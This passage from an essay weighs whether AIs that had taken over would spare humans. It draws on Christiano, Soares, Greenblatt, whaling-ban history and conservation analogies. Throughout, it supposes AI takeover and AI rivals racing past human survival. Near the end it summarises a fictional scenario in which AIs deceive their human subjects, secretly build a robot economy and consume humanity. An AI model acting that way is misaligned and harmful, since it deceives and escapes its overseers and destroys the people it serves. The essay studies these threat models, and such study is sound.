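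That argument seems too strong, because training could partly succeed. Human rulers have often seized power illegally and still been reluctant to massacre their subjects. An AI might similarly be ambitious and still have some reluctance to kill.

Christiano and Soares argued about the same question in the comments under Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano describes Yudkowsky as listing about ten accidents of human history that made people kind, such as the need to trade favours, and concluding that AIs would almost certainly lack kindness. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the list. He argues that if so many separate things can make a species kinder, other minds have probably been through some of their own, and that AIs in particular learn from human writing and are rewarded for being helpful. This is a reason to doubt that the probability of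 AI kindness is near zero, but it doesn't settle whether it is 10 percent or 80 percent.

### Why a little care might not be enough

A preference can be slight in two different ways. To adapt another of the reader's examples, suppose an AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each extra star as a gain of 1,000. It would give up at most 8 million stars to save 8 billion people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of galaxies within reach at about 4 billion, and ours has roughly 100 billion stars. If the others are similar, one trillionth of the total is 400 million stars, so an AI that had to give up that share to save everyone would let them die, because it is 50 times the most this AI would give up.

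Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of care, in which an AI sets aside a small fraction of its resources however rich it becomes. He thinks this is fairly natural, since hardly anyone would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. People often budget this way, but nobody knows whether an AI would.

Greenblatt also lists cases in which his kind of care would fail, such as when the AI is impatient. If it valued everything 10 percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 0.8 percent of what it cared about, which is 8 million times a billionth. But impatience also helps humans in some ways, because an impatient AI has less to gain from a long takeover and more reason to accept a deal that people offer now.

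A patient AI might never get round to sparing humans. People and organisations are bad at looking after tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take few resources. Greenblatt thinks AIs in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might manage this better than we do, and that such neglect is possible but unlikely.

### Ten rivals and a one-month delay

Competition is a more serious problem, because it can keep AIs from sparing humans even when they care about humans and are neither impatient nor forgetful. Suppose ten AIs each control a tenth of an industry that doubles every year, and they will later divide the galaxies in proportion to each AI's size. To keep the Earth habitable, all ten must stop building for a month.

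If all ten stop, each keeps its 10 percent share and loses less than a billionth of its future resources to the delay. If only one stops, the other nine grow by about 6 percent in the meantime (2^(1/12) ≈ 1.06). Its share falls to 1 / (1 + 9 × 1.06), or 9.5 percent, so it loses about 5 percent of what it would have had. That is about 50 million times what it would lose if all ten stopped, and people still die because the others keep building.

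If the other nine stop, the tenth can raise its share to 1.06 / (9 + 1.06), or 10.5 percent, by carrying on. It will stop only if it is willing to give up about 5 percent of its future to save humanity. If each of the ten AIs were willing to give up only a thousandth of its future, they would all prefer to stop together, but each would do better by carrying on, whatever the others did, so they would face another prisoner's dilemma. Faster growth makes the dilemma worse. If industry doubled every month, an AI that stopped alone would end up with only 5.3 percent.

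A binding agreement among AIs would reduce what they give up to spare humans from 5 percent to less than a billionth. AIs might make such agreements more easily than governments do, for example if they could inspect one another's code, but this is only a guess. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long contests over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. In that case there would be no coordination problem, and people's lives would depend on that AI's goals.

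Competition could also change which AIs exist. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) considers AIs that sometimes fail and need humans to restore them. If people restore well-behaved AIs first, those AIs can outlast the others. But this advantage fades as AIs learn to restore themselves, or become so numerous that each gets little human help. Even if some good behaviour survives, the amount that helps AIs multiply may be less than humans need to stay alive.

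### How whaling nations agreed to stop

Whaling countries once faced a similar problem, since any country that stopped hunting left more whales for its rivals. They belonged to the International Whaling Commission, which began in 1946 as a "whaler's club" of 14 nations, according to Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling, a defining moment, turns 40* (2026). On 23 July 1982 its members voted for a phased ban on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986. Reuters reported the vote as 25 to 7, just over the three-quarters majority needed.

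The ban was possible partly because most countries had little to lose. Hunters had already killed so many whales that the industry was shrinking, and some fleets had stopped before the vote. Countries that did not hunt whales had also joined the commission. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, counts only ten members still whaling commercially in 1982.

The commission could not force countries to obey its whaling rules, but the United States could put some pressure on them. American law allowed the government to take away a country's fishing rights in American waters if that country undermined the rules. In 1984 Japan promised to end commercial whaling, and the United States agreed not to punish it. The threat was less effective by 1988, when President Reagan withdrew Japan's fishing rights because it was killing whales under research permits, since Japan no longer had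 any quota there to lose.

Japan, the Soviet Union, Chile, Norway and Peru formally objected to the ban, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. Peru soon withdrew its objection, but Norway used its own to resume commercial whaling in 1993. Japan hunted under research permits until it left the commission in 2019, and it still hunts in its own waters. Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that let it continue whaling. EIA's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) estimates that Japan, Norway and Iceland had killed more than 44,000 whales since 1986, or about 1,150 a year.

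The ban has lasted despite these defections. In October 2026, a proposal that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling failed (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). Iceland's government plans to introduce a permanent whaling ban in February 2027. If parliament passes it, only Norway and Japan will still hunt whales commercially (Williams, 2026, *Iceland towards ban on whaling*).

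The whaling moratorium shows that rivals can restrain themselves for the sake of animals when they give up little by doing so. But it survived defectors for reasons that might not apply to AIs. Norway did not become more powerful than its neighbours by hunting whales, whereas an AI that kept building while others paused would control more of the economy every month. Whale populations could recover while three countries went on hunting, but a single AI that ruined the climate could kill people everywhere. And in a race among AIs, there might be no equivalent of the non-whaling countries, which could vote for restraint without giving anything up. So if many AIs compete, human survival is less likely than the moratorium's success suggests.

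Ending most of the hunting did not make whales safe from people either. The commission estimates that fishing gear accidentally kills more than 300,000 whales, dolphins and porpoises a year. AIs could likewise agree never to attack humans and still displace them on a huge scale.

### Uploads, shelters or an intact Earth

The whaling ban protects populations but allows some killing. NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission* notes that the commission lets native communities in Greenland, Russia, the United States and St Vincent and the Grenadines hunt whales for their own needs. Conservationists can accept this if the species is secure. An AI that set out to preserve humanity might think the same way, so it matters what it would be trying to preserve.

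Greenblatt describes three options, which would require very different amounts of resources. An upload is a working copy of a person's mind, made by scanning the brain and run on a computer.

| What AIs preserve | Share of long-run resources | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded minds | About a trillionth, or less | Their bodies die, but computers run copies of their minds |
| People in shelters | More than uploads, less than an intact Earth | Their bodies survive, but the oceans may boil outside |
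| An intact Earth | Probably less than a billionth | They can go on living where they live now |

An AI that cared only a little might choose the option that satisfied it with the fewest resources, and it might not even run the uploads. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the essay's author describes a method that would use even less, in which an AI keeps human genetic data and an archive of the internet and recreates humanity when this is more convenient. Everyone now alive would die. A conservationist who stores seeds from a threatened plant does something similar, and few people would object on behalf of the plant.

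People disagree about whether an upload would be the same person. Greenblatt counts uploading as death unless the person agrees to it or would be content with it on reflection. He expects an AI with any kindness to respect this, because keeping people physically alive would take so few extra resources. One critic replies that consent would mean little if AIs had first left people with only death or a bare shelter as alternatives. Another reader suspects that many religious people would rather die than have AIs upload them.

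### What conservationists accept and people would not

Conservation often sacrifices the freedom of individual animals, and sometimes their lives, for the good of the species. In 1987 American conservationists captured the last wild California condor to breed the species in captivity. Sweden wants to halve its wolf population without eliminating it. Even mountain gorillas, whose recovery is one of conservation's great successes, number only about a thousand.

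*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that more than 80 percent of horses disappeared after their numbers peaked around 1910. The same fall in the human population would leave about 1.6 billion people. Humans would still be exceptionally secure for a large mammal by conservation standards, even though the loss would be the worst thing that had ever happened to them.

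People also choose which parts of nature to protect. If Anyone Builds It, by Yudkowsky and Soares, notes that pandas have many defenders, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out in obscurity. People might prefer to eliminate some species, such as the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and to alter others. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their way out. If people had the technology, they might make the flies numb their victims or lay their eggs in plants instead.

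An AI with a similar urge to preserve nature might find some human states of mind as repellent as we find the screwworm's way of life. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could breed music or loneliness out of humans. These examples are speculative, but whoever wants to preserve something usually also has opinions about how it ought to be.

Christiano thinks most people would not treat intelligent beings this way. He expects people would try something else if the creatures they were trying to help hated the result. Humans, unlike screwworms, could tell an AI what they wanted to keep, such as their music. The parasites are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if AIs cared about people's own wishes, but a better one if AIs cared about humanity as a kind of natural wonder.

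Kindness towards individuals does not guarantee that anyone will preserve their species. One participant in the debate with Christiano would spend a large fraction of his resources to end factory farming, yet would not mind a future without chickens. Another worries that an AI with many small preferences might want to exercise power over people as well as protect them, and thinks he might prefer death to whatever it decided to do. Christiano accepts that an AI could care about humans in a way that conflicts with what they want.

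### The pets of a kind master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even if AIs kept the Earth intact and treated people well, the result would still be a disaster. He begins with a 1970 remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky about computers that gained control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

Sparrow relies on a theory of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this view, you are unfree if someone else can interfere in your choices whenever they like, even if they never do. A dog may roam the house, but only while its owner allows it. Citizens can be free under a government because they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. People could not overthrow an AI much more intelligent than them. They would have good reason to flatter it, as pets try to please their owners, in case its attitude changed.

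Sparrow argues that even if an AI consulted people and did only what they decided, they would still be at its mercy as long as it could stop listening. He allows that people might remain free if the AI could never want to act against them, but he doubts that anyone could build in such a limit. Making its motives permanent would also lock in any mistakes in them. He concludes that people who value freedom have a strong reason to halt research that might produce such an AI.

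A pet is still much better off than a dead animal. Another participant in Christiano's exchange with Soares argues that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. A life without political power also need not be poor or short. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that AIs that spared humans would let them run their own affairs within a small share of the universe, because allowing personal freedom would take almost none of the AIs' resources. Giving humans enough resources to rival the AIs would take a lot.

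This reply is right about the choice between captivity and death, but Sparrow compares captivity with never building such an AI. Someone could agree with him that people should not take the risk and still hope that any AI that did take over would be a kind master.

To protect themselves, AIs might also restrict what people do, for example to stop them from building a rival AI. The same participant suggests that AIs could assign several AI police to every person using trivial resources, and otherwise let people live in great comfort. There is already more than one conservation worker for every two mountain gorillas. But rangers mainly protect the gorillas from poachers, whereas the AI police would protect AIs from the people they watched.

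People could transfer some power to AIs without becoming captives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human control over important decisions on a scale from 0 to 1. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take back their authority. They become permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to recover it, which could happen even while they were numerous and rich.

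Self-government also matters for survival. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which people who accept two AI systems as their government fight a world war against people who reject them. The AIs end up ruling the survivors and give them pleasant lives, including AI companions that many fall in love with. The AIs, originally built to run companies, then secretly build a robot economy that does not need people. The survivors don't notice because they no longer have the power to investigate security matters. When the robots are ready, the AIs use the biosphere, including the remaining humans, as fuel and building material.

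Those AIs never cared about people, so the story doesn't show that caring AIs become cruel. But the survivors could not have told real care from false care. Gorillas depend on people in much the same way, since their protection lasts only as long as someone is willing to provide it. If humans kept the power to inspect AIs and refuse their plans, they would have some chance of noticing that the care was false, or had ended, while they could still act.
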